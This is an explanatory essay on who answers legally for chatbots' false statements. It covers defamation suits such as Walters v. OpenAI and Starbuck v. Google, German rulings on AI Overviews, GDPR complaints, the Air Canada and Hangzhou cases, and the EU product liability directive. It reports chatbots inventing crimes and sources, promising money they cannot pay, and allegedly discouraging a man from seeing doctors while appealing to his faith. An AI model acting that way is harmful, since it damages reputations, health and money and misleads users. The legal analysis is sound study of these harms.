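Uncertainty about how often a falsehood occurs makes its expected harm equally uncertain. If a falsehood would cause a loss of $10 million, and testers know only that it occurs between once in 10,000 answers and once in a million, the expected loss is anywhere from $10 to $1,000 per answer. Grouping rates into categories hides this uncertainty without reducing it, because "very low" covers every rate below 1%, including rates a thousand times apart. For the gravest harms, a deployer may do better to work out how the damage could occur and block it, for example by having a pharmacist confirm every dose,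 than to wait for a reliable estimate.

### Small harms to many people

A severity scale can also undercount harms that are individually trivial. In the scale for medical notes, an inconvenience to one patient is "minor" and an inconvenience to several is "significant", one class higher, whether it affects two people or two million. But if two million people each lose ten minutes to a false answer, they lose about 333,000 hours in total. The seven-point scores for health advice can't be added up to measure total harm either, because they rank answers without measuring how much worse one is than another.

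The voting study has a similar gap. It found that 13.9% of answers were faulty and 5.9% could mislead a voter, so the other 8% were wrong or outdated without any obvious effect on someone's ability to vote. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) had warned about such errors two years earlier, describing "hundreds of small mistakes" that might together make voting seem so complicated and contradictory that people give up. A grader who looks at one answer at a time would miss this effect, because no single answer causes it.

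The expected-harm formula adds up small losses, so enough wasted minutes will eventually outweigh a death. Many people would not accept that. A deployer can let buyers weigh the harms themselves by publishing the number of errors in each severity class, the number of answers checked, and the definition of each class. A hospital could then refuse any product with a known fatal error, however much time it saved.

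## Who answers for false statements about a person or company?

A person falsely accused by a chatbot may lose a job or a customer without ever seeing the conversation, though the user who asked may lose nothing. People in that position have mostly turned to defamation law, which developed for speakers and publishers who chose their own words. In Europe they can also use data-protection law. Someone who loses money by acting on a false answer has a different kind of claim, against whoever supplied the answer.

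### What a claimant has to prove

A person or company suing for defamation in the United States must generally show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else and was at fault, and that the statement caused them harm. Some of these elements are easier to apply to machine-written text than others.

Courts usually judge whether something is a statement of fact by how a reasonable reader would understand it, so it matters little that nobody meant anything by a chatbot's words. It is harder to decide whether a reader who knows that chatbots make mistakes can reasonably take an answer as fact.

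In defamation law, publication means that at least one person other than the subject received the statement. A chatbot generates a new answer for each user, so a man who finds a false accusation in his own conversation hasn't shown that anyone else received it. The company's logs might show that someone did, but he normally can't see them until discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence.

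Fault is the hardest element to apply to a model's output. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which the Supreme Court defined in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) as knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Knowledge and recklessness are states of mind, but nobody at the company had read the sentence before the model produced it. A claimant therefore has to point to some other human decision, such as releasing a model that sometimes errs or ignoring a report of a particular error.

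As for harm, some states presume it for certain grave accusations, a doctrine called defamation per se. Others, including Tennessee, require proof.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint posted on the web. ChatGPT described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real complaint had nothing to do with him. Riehl didn't publish the accusation, but Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which means she decided the case without a trial because the evidence left nothing for a jury to settle.

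Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI, calls this the first case to accuse a generative AI company of defamation over an output, and says it won on "multiple independent grounds". On the first ground, the judge decided that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the dismissal was supported by OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT sometimes gives inaccurate information and by Riehl's admission that he did not believe the accusation.

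Both grounds depend on who the reader is. Riehl had used ChatGPT before and could check the summary against the real complaint. A landlord looking up a prospective tenant would have seen the same warnings but might well have believed the answer. General warnings had little effect on what users did in the trials described earlier, so a rule that a warning alone makes belief unreasonable would not fit the evidence well.

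The second ground was fault. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) described Walters as a nationally known public figure, and the judge agreed, so Walters had to prove actual malice. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The judge found no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that this particular output would probably be false. She also found no negligence, because Walters had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently. Treating the release of an imperfect system as negligent in itself would have come close to imposing liability without fault.

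The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and the judge held that the evidence rebutted any presumption of harm. Georgia law also ruled out punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing.

The ruling has limited reach. It came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. A claimant also would not have faced most of these obstacles if the developer had ignored a request to correct the accusation and a customer had then believed it and left.

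### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, did complain before suing. In his *Complaint*, Starbuck (2025) accuses Google of spreading "radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years. The case rests on 22 answers that he says Google's AI gave between 14 August and 17 October 2025. According to these answers, several women had accused him of sexual assault, he had been involved in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Some answers mentioned an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Starbuck also alleges that the chatbot invented sources for its claims. Google doesn't contend that any of the 22 answers is true.

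Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. On a motion to dismiss, a Delaware judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the claimant could conceivably win. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, but argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damages.

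To show publication, Starbuck relied partly on the chatbot's own statement that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google replied that he could hardly call the system an incorrigible source of falsehoods and then rely on its word. Adams let the allegation stand because it was at least possible that the system tracks its users and had reported the number correctly. The figure is weak evidence, because a model that can produce an exact birthday without any record of it can produce an exact user count in the same way. Starbuck also alleges that two people approached him after reading false answers, one of whom believed he had taken part in the riot. Their testimony would be much better evidence, but he hasn't named them, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that identifying them could be a problem later.

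Google relied on Walters, but Adams gave several reasons why that case didn't help Google at this stage. Delaware law requires the claimant to show only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that the reader believed it. The Georgia judge had also seen evidence about which warnings Riehl received, whereas Adams had no evidence of what Google's users saw. She held that emotional distress would be enough for damages even under Tennessee's stricter law, and Starbuck had described fearing an attack on himself or his family.

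### Can notice or a chatbot's "confession" show malice?

The claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. It is not enough that the company as a whole had sufficient information. Starbuck mainly argues that Google knew because he had told it. In December 2023 he posted on X about falsehoods from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee exchanged emails with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He later sent two letters, dated 31 July and 12 August 2025, which reached Google's legal department.

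Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the suit as one about Bard, but all 22 answers came after those letters and long after Google had merged Bard into Gemini. Adams reasoned that the letters may have described the same accusations and reached people who could have stopped the accusations but did nothing. If Starbuck proves that, a jury could find that Google knew. Neither side gave the court the letters, so their contents are still unknown.

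Walters lacked a person at the company with reason to think a particular statement was false, and notice would supply one. Notice works best when the model keeps repeating one accusation. If Starbuck's letters complained about the riot and the model then invented a shooting, Google would have known that its system made up crimes about him, but not necessarily that it would make up this one. Starbuck could argue that an editor whose reporter had repeatedly invented crimes about the same man would be reckless to print the next story unchecked. Google could argue that it has no editor reading each output, and that the first answers in the case date from only two days after the second letter. Adams didn't have to choose between these arguments.

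The other theory relies on Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics the company's executives disagree with. Google says he used manipulative prompts to get that response. Adams called the theory sensational but refused to reject it before discovery, because the system could conceivably examine its own design and report on it accurately.

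That seems unlikely. A language model usually has no access to its developers' private motives, and a leading question makes an admission more likely whether or not the admission is true. Internal emails and training records would be far better evidence for either side, and the parties may obtain them through discovery.

A court's refusal to dismiss a case also predicts little about the result. Walters survived a motion to dismiss in January 2024 but lost sixteen months later (Superior Court of Gwinnett County, 2025). Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. He dropped a similar case against Meta, so it produced no ruling on these questions.

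### Google's own words, according to a Munich court

German courts can order a company to stop making a statement without finding anyone at fault. The leading decision so far is the Munich Regional Court's judgment of 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026), which the press reported in June. It concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results.

Two Munich publishing companies brought the case. When someone typed the name of their online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". In January 2026 that search produced an overview beginning "Yes", which described the business as known for dubious practices. The overviews linked the publishers to unrelated companies, accused them of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions, and advised readers what to do about it. One cited source, a law firm's warning about a different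 business, didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers emailed Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had still produced a similar text.

German law distinguishes direct from indirect "interferers" (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). A search engine that only lists other people's pages is an indirect interferer, and is liable only after being notified of a manifest infringement. Google claimed this protection, but the court treated it as a direct interferer, responsible for its own statement. The overview had its own wording and structure, and drew conclusions that none of the linked pages contained. The court attributed the results to Google because it had introduced the AI and controlled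 its algorithms.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker isn't excused just because the audience could have discovered the falsehood by further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers. A false headline can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overview was complete in itself and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

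Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That describes a faithful summary, but not an overview that invents a connection between two companies. The court saw a gap in the protection of victims. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, because those pages had never made the accusation. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false statement that took some investigation to disprove.

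The court also considered whether the output deserved protection as free speech. It classed some of the accusations as opinions, which German law protects strongly even when they are unreasonable. But it gave Google's interest less weight because the opinions came from an algorithm rather than a person's conviction and rested on false facts.

The publishers lost on two points. The court refused to ban the statement that they worked with a debt collector, because it thought the statement too harmless to require Google to prove it true, and the publishers hadn't proved it false. It also refused to ban an accusation that appeared in neither overview and was at most an inference a reader might draw. Because the publishers had complained, the judges left open whether a company's duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains.

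### Proving that a falsehood has gone

By the time of the hearing, the same search produced a different overview, which included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that the danger had passed. The court disagreed, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the old statements again.

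Language models sample their answers, so the same question can produce an accusation in one answer and not in the next. Suppose a system makes an accusation in 2% of its answers to a certain question. Someone who asks ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), so ten clean answers are little evidence that it never appears. If 10,000 other people ask, about 200 will read it. A newspaper can remove an article and show that it is gone, but a developer can only show that a sentence has become rare, or block it with separate software.

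The injunction carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation but awards the publishers no compensation. Google must also pay 80% of the legal costs, according to Connor (2026) in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. Google said in June that it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final.

### Other German rulings

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected a company's application against Google over AI Overviews (LG Berlin II, 2026). The company, part of a perfume group, relied on trademark and competition law to object to AI texts that named its brands and pointed readers towards cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that a company infringes a trademark only if it uses the sign in its own commercial communication. The court thought a reasonable user would see the texts as search information, since Google sells no perfume,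 and the texts largely repeated the results below them.

The two decisions are compatible because the Berlin court was deciding a different legal question, and the texts it considered stayed close to their sources. But the decisions leave many cases between them unresolved. For example, an overview that repeats one website's lie goes no further than its source, but it can still state the lie in Google's voice without expressing doubt.

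In autumn 2026, the Regional Court in Aachen issued a second German ruling against Google over false statements. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital. On 28 August 2026, a colleague alerted him to what Google's AI Mode, a part of the search engine that writes full answers, produced when someone entered his name with the German word for being released from one's duties. The answer attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor.

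The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also failed, and searches with other terms brought up similar texts. Schebitz (2026) reported in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* on 8 October that the court had then prohibited the false answers in urgent proceedings, less than six weeks after the doctor first learned of them.

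In this case each accusation may have been true of somebody. Checking only that the conviction appeared in a reliable source would not have caught the mistake, which was about whom the source described. Google had also received a specific complaint with an explanation, so the Aachen case is a weaker test than the Munich case of whether a company should answer for unreported errors.

### The data-protection route

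The doctor could also have relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, but the Munich publishers could not, because it protects only individuals. Its accuracy principle requires an organisation that processes personal data to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The complainant doesn't have to show damage to his reputation or prove anyone's state of mind, and the error can be as minor as a wrong birthday.

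In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed its first such complaint with the Austrian data protection authority, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and could block certain information about him only by blocking other information as well.

In March 2025 noyb filed a much more serious complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it said he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. He has no criminal record. The story included his correct home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which would have made it more convincing to anyone who knew him. Noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model, and to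 fine the company.

ChatGPT stopped giving this answer after OpenAI connected it to web search, but noyb objects that the false information may remain inside the model. By early December 2026, no authority appears to have published a decision on Holmen's complaint or the earlier one. The Austrian authority had passed the earlier complaint to its Irish counterpart, which received it in September 2024, because OpenAI's European business is based in Ireland. Someone who needs an accusation to stop within a month is therefore better off seeking an urgent injunction like the one the Aachen court issued, if they can afford a lawyer.

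### Why a model is harder to correct than a database

An employee can change a person's birthday in a customer database by editing one field, and every later search will return the new date. A language model has no such field, because its parameters jointly determine the probability of every sentence it can write. The parameters that affect an answer about Holmen also affect answers about other people.

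There may also be no false record to correct. Probably no web page accused Holmen of murder. More likely, the model had learned a few facts about him and the typical form of crime reports, and sampled the rest. Deleting the true text about him from the training data could leave the model with even less information about him and make another false claim more likely.

Retraining a model is expensive and doesn't guarantee that a particular falsehood will disappear. Editing selected parameters may correct the answer to one question but fail when someone words the question differently, or change the model's answers about related facts. Web search can supply the right information if the system uses it and finds a page about the right person. A filter that blocks a name is the most dependable way to stop an accusation, but it also blocks true statements and affects other people with the same name.

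Lawyers also disagree about what the right to correction applies to. In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people can demand correction of its outputs but not of the model. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that whether a model stores personal data depends on the particular model. If the Hamburg view prevails, a reliable filter might satisfy the law. Noyb wants more, because it considers a falsehood hidden from users to be inaccurate data that the company still processes.

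### Does Section 230 protect AI developers?

In the United States, an internet company facing a defamation claim would normally invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a lie on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network, even if the network knew about the lie.

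The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped to create, because the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. ORF Middle East argues that such safe harbours rest on the assumption that the intermediary isn't the author, which generative AI unsettles. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so falls outside the protection, but his remark was not a ruling.

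A developer could reply that its model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt. That reply is stronger when a chatbot repeats an accusation from a web page, because another provider made the accusation and the developer can plausibly compare itself to a search engine. If the model invented the accusation, as Starbuck alleges and as seems to have happened to Walters, it's hard to identify another provider, since the user usually supplied only a name and no page contained the claim.

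No US appeals court appears to have settled whether Section 230 gives companies immunity for what their language models generate. Judge Cason decided the Walters case on defamation law, and Google did not rely on Section 230 in any of the three arguments in its motion against Starbuck. Google may have thought a Section 230 defence would fail, or preferred not to risk an unfavourable precedent while it had other ways to win. If a court granted immunity, Starbuck's letters would no longer matter, because Section 230 generally protects a service even after it has been told of a falsehood.

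## Who pays when someone acts on a false answer?

Defamation law does little for a person who loses money or health by believing a chatbot, because the false answer is usually about something other than that person, such as a fare or a medicine. In common-law countries the usual claim is for negligent misrepresentation. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Chinese and German law arrange the requirements differently, but a claimant there normally has to prove fault, causation and damage too.

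A careless company may owe nothing if nobody acts on its chatbot's false answer, because the answer causes no loss. Someone badly injured by a chatbot may also be owed nothing if the company was careful, which is the main reason some people want strict liability instead.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to a chatbot on the site, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page whose policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't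 pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found for Moffatt on every element. Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", a phrase that later accounts often attribute to the airline. He called the argument remarkable because the chatbot was just part of a website for which Air Canada was plainly responsible.

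Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The experiments described earlier support him, because users in them seldom opened the links a chatbot supplied.

Moffatt had asked for $880 (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what he calculated Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages were $20 too low. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of $670.88, but two of the additions are each wrong by $10.

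The case is famous for its principle but weak as a precedent. In an email to fellow academic lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the case a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The employee who represented the airline didn't file the contract terms it relied on, so Rivers never had to decide whether such terms could protect a company.

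Air Canada also gave no information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before the public release of ChatGPT, so the false answer may well have been fixed text that a person had written. Reasonable care is simple with fixed text, because someone can read it and compare it with the policy. Nobody can read all of a language model's answers in advance, so a court would have to decide how much testing and filtering is enough.

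### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In what Chinese lawyers describe as the country's first lawsuit over an AI hallucination, a court in Hangzhou considered how much care is enough. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the legal newspaper 浙江法治报, gives the fullest account. On 29 June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave false information about one of the university's campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) if the answer was wrong. After he pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

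The court rejected his claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. It held that the offer of 100,000 yuan was not binding. Under Chinese law an AI system is not a person, so it can neither make its own promises nor act as the company's agent or messenger. The company hadn't used the model to communicate an offer, and it had never indicated that it would stand by whatever the model generated. The judges also thought ordinary users had no good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.

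This is compatible with *Moffatt*, where Air Canada had to pay because it carelessly misdescribed its own refund policy, not because its chatbot had made a contract. The Hangzhou company's chatbot, by contrast, misdescribed somebody else's campus.

Liang would have had an easier case if the court had applied product liability, which in China doesn't require proof of fault. The judges gave four reasons for refusing:

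- The chatbot was a service with no specific purpose and no workable standard for inspecting its quality.
- The information it generated was not normally highly dangerous.
- The provider couldn't sufficiently foresee or control what the chatbot would generate.
- Strict liability might burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

The second reason applies much better to a question about a campus than to one about a drug. The third is true of a single answer but less so of many answers taken together, because a developer can't predict which false birthday its model will produce, but it can measure how often the model produces one and train it to abstain more.

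After choosing fault liability, the court set out what a careful provider must do. It must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits, warn users prominently that answers may be inaccurate, and use industry-standard technical measures to make answers more reliable. For ordinary facts, the provider must make an effort to be accurate but does not have to guarantee accuracy. The court found no fault because the company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, and had used retrieval.

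Liang also failed to prove causation or loss. He said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts, but he offered no proof of either. The court found that the false answer hadn't materially affected his decisions about where to apply. He had noticed the mistake during the conversation.

The warning is the weak point in this reasoning, since general notices do little to change what users do. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court did expect more in serious cases. Providers must give a conspicuous warning at the right moment when a professional question affects someone's safety or property, and services for health care, counselling or emotional companionship must also meet higher technical standards. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons based this account on the court's own summary because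 the judgment was unpublished.

China's Supreme People's Court has since adopted fault liability nationally, in 24 provisions on AI disputes issued on 7 September 2026. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the provisions are a policy document to guide judges and create no new law, though they carry considerable weight in practice. A claimant must prove fault unless an existing statute provides otherwise. To decide fault, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how much risk it posed, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how far they could foresee and control it.

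These factors allow a court to demand much more of a medical chatbot than of Liang's. But the claimant still has to find out what the company did, and the company holds most of the evidence. Zhao notes that in copyright cases a court may order a developer to produce records of its training data and of how its model operates. She mentions no similar rule for people injured by a false answer.

### The pastor's lawsuit

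Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. He alleges that months of advice from ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, kept him away from doctors while blood clots developed in his lungs. According to Quartz (2026), he had asked about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT told him to stay home and rest in a recliner, and that he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes.

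Tech Justice Law's press release for Winters's lawsuit, *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, lists eight causes of action, including negligence and breaches of California's consumer-protection and privacy laws. His lawyers also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without authorisation and of exploiting his religious beliefs to keep him talking. Winters says that he nearly died and lost his job, his ministry and his home. OpenAI says its chatbot isn't meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on any part of the case.

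The table compares his allegations with the two decided cases.

| | Moffatt | Liang | Winters (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Owed by a seller to its customer | Owed, but only to make reasonable efforts | Not yet decided |
| False statement | Refund available after travel | University campus | Cause of his symptoms |
| Carelessness | Yes | No | Too few safeguards |
| Reasonable reliance | Yes | None on the "promise" | Followed the advice for months |
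| Causation | Would not have flown at full fare | Decisions not affected | Treatment came too late |
| Loss | $650.88 | None proved | Near-fatal illness, lost career |

Winters has by far the greatest loss but will probably find causation harder to prove than Moffatt did. He must show that he would have gone to hospital sooner without ChatGPT, and that earlier treatment would have spared him some of the harm. OpenAI could cite the trial by Bean and colleagues, in which people using GPT-4o or another model chose the right course of action about as often as people without one. But an average across many users is weak evidence about one man who allegedly got the same bad advice for months.

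The parties will also dispute whether it was reasonable to rely on a chatbot for this. A general disclaimer favours OpenAI, but the complaint alleges that the model wrote with a doctor's authority and appealed to Winters's faith, which would make the disclaimer easier to forget. A warm style made people more likely to accept wrong answers in Yazan and colleagues' quiz, although their health did not depend on the answers.

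The claim about practising medicine would avoid part of this dispute, because people are entitled to rely on a doctor. But a judge would first have to accept that a company practises medicine when its software answers a question about symptoms.

OpenAI faces similar claims elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes a mother who says her son trusted ChatGPT and got false information about drugs. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on an earlier version that is no longer available. That might matter to a court deciding whether to order changes to the product, but it doesn't rebut a claim for damages, which concerns harm already done. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida has also sued, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice. A state enforcing a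 law against deceptive marketing doesn't usually have to prove that a particular person relied on a particular answer.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

Consumers in the European Union will soon be able to bring some claims over software without proving carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product-liability rules from 1985 and expressly makes software a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. As corrected by the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), the new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

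The 1985 rules still apply to products already on sale, but a substantially modified product counts as new. A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after an update that both created or increased a hazard and changed the chatbot's performance or purpose in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, including misuse, and the needs of its intended users. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. In the Hangzhou case, by contrast, prominent notices helped the provider win.

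Strict liability under the directive is narrower than the term suggests, because the claimant still has to prove a defect. One false answer doesn't necessarily show that a chatbot is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the later release of a better model isn't enough to show it either. A judge deciding what rate of dangerous errors the public should tolerate will be asking roughly what rate a reasonable developer would have achieved.

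The directive makes this proof easier. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

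A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. Developers will struggle to use this defence for hallucinations in general, since they have published so much about the problem. National governments may exclude the defence for particular kinds of product.

Under the directive, only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used for work. A claim for any of these also covers the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income, but financial loss alone gives no claim. Moffatt's overpayment would therefore fall outside the directive, and so would Liang's missed application, even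 if he had proved it. Both would have to use national rules on contract or negligence, which the directive leaves intact.

### Is an answer software or information?

Recital 13, one of the directive's introductory notes, could exclude most confident falsehoods. Under it, information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had already reached a similar result for print in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product.

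A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is like the text of an e-book. If a false dose in an e-book gives the reader no legal claim, it would be odd for the same words from a chatbot to give one.

The opposing argument is that the claimant is complaining about the software rather than the text as such. Unlike an e-book, which is a finished file that somebody wrote, a chatbot is software that produces new text while it runs. According to the same recital, software can cause damage "through its execution". Under another recital, algorithms should be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, and manufacturers are responsible for products designed so that they can develop unexpected behaviour. The directive also counts a continuous supply of traffic data as a component of a navigation system. Information can therefore contribute to a defect, at least when a product depends on it.

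The second reading seems better for a service built to give individual advice, because its makers chose the model, the sources and the safeguards that determine how dangerous its answers are. It is less convincing for a search tool that displays a paragraph from someone else's page. The article that defines "product" doesn't mention information, and recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding. No court can have applied the directive to a chatbot yet, so neither a developer nor an injured user can be sure whether it makes the developer liable.

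### Fault or strict liability?

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identifies the choice between these two rules as a core dispute about AI agents. In simple cases, both rules should lead a company to take the same precautions. Suppose a health chatbot injures ten people a year, and each injury costs €40,000. Having a pharmacist review answers about doses would cost €200,000 a year and prevent eight of the injuries. A further system would cost €300,000 and prevent the other two.

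Under fault liability, a company that omitted the pharmacist would be careless, because spending €200,000 would have avoided €320,000 of harm. It wouldn't be careless to omit the further system, which costs far more than the €80,000 of harm it prevents. Under strict liability, the company would make the same choices to save money, but it would also compensate the two remaining victims for their €80,000 loss, which they would bear themselves under fault liability.

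Strict liability matters for language models because some falsehoods will remain after any reasonable precaution. A company can spread the cost of those falsehoods across all its customers, but an injured person usually has no way to spread it. Strict liability also means the claimant doesn't have to explain what a careful developer would have done, which Mark Walters failed to do in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

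Fault liability is also weak when courts judge care by normal industry practice, as the Hangzhou court did. If every developer releases models that guess too readily, releasing one may count as reasonable. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that liability without fault would give companies a reason to invest in safeguards until the penalties were much smaller than their profits. One reader objected that this could be an indirect way of banning AI development.

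The objection is partly right, because a company that paid for every falsehood would withhold many answers that do more good than harm. Liability works like the error penalty L on a test, except that the company pays it in money. Suppose a correct answer earns the company 1 cent and a wrong one costs it €1 in damages. L is then 100, so the company should let its model answer only when the model is more than 99% sure. But if a correct answer benefits the user and the company by 50 cents in total, the L that reflects everyone's gains and losses is only 2, and the threshold is 67%. The company could bring the two thresholds closer by charging more for answers, but this is difficult for a free service.

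In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Hong Wu rejects another common argument for strict liability, maintaining that lawmakers can't justify it merely by labelling an activity "high-risk". Wu adds that judging fault allows a fuller assessment of what each party did. A judge at the Hangzhou court warned in 浙江法治报 that heavy liability early in a technology's development could have a chilling effect.

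These arguments are more persuasive for some losses than for others. One false answer about a share price could cost thousands of investors money, and a company that had to cover all their losses regardless of fault might be unable to offer the service. Physical injuries are fewer and easier to insure, and the people who suffer them need compensation more. The directive's distinction between personal injury and purely financial loss is therefore sensible, though it means someone like Moffatt must prove carelessness to recover a few hundred dollars.

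### Developer or deployer?

After the Munich ruling against Google, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so liability would start with the deployer. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes, and a doctor is liable for dangerously wrong advice. If using AI removed that liability, businesses would have a reason to replace careful employees with unreliable software.

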